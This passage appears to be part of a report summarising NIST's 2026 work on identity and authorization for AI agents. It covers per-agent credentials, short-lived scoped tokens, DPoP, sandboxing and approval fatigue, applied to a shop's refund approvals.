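In February 2026 NIST published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which consists mostly of questions. Its questions include whether organizations should tie an agent's identity to particular hardware, and how they would enforce this. Others are how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys, and how to link an agent to the person who approves its actions. The standards under consideration include OAuth, SPIFFE and the Model Context Protocol. The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

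NIST's August blog post, *Back to the Future*, draws on those responses and gives more direct advice. Each agent should have its own identifier and credentials, linked to the user or system that operates it, and should not borrow a person's login. Organizations should replace permanent API keys with short-lived tokens that specify the recipient and allow only what the task needs. NIST also recommends DPoP to protect against token theft. For agents on a person's own computer, it advises a hardened environment or a sandbox, because an agent that uses the person's account can impersonate them.

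NIST also warns that frequent approval requests lead to the kind of fatigue Anthropic found among testers of its coding agent. Following this advice, the shop would set tight limits on routine refunds and require the manager's passkey only for unusual ones. NIST suggests that organizations first check their identity and access management systems against current standards, because agents will make existing gaps worse.

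None of this covers how the shop should run a verifier or when it should refuse a machine. The project also starts with agents inside an organization, which can control both the agents and the systems they use. Booth and colleagues leave outside agents from untrusted sources for later, although a payment service open to the public has to deal with those too. The project's page, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the project as soliciting comments. NIST has released a summary of the responses and plans a practice guide with an example system built from commercial products.
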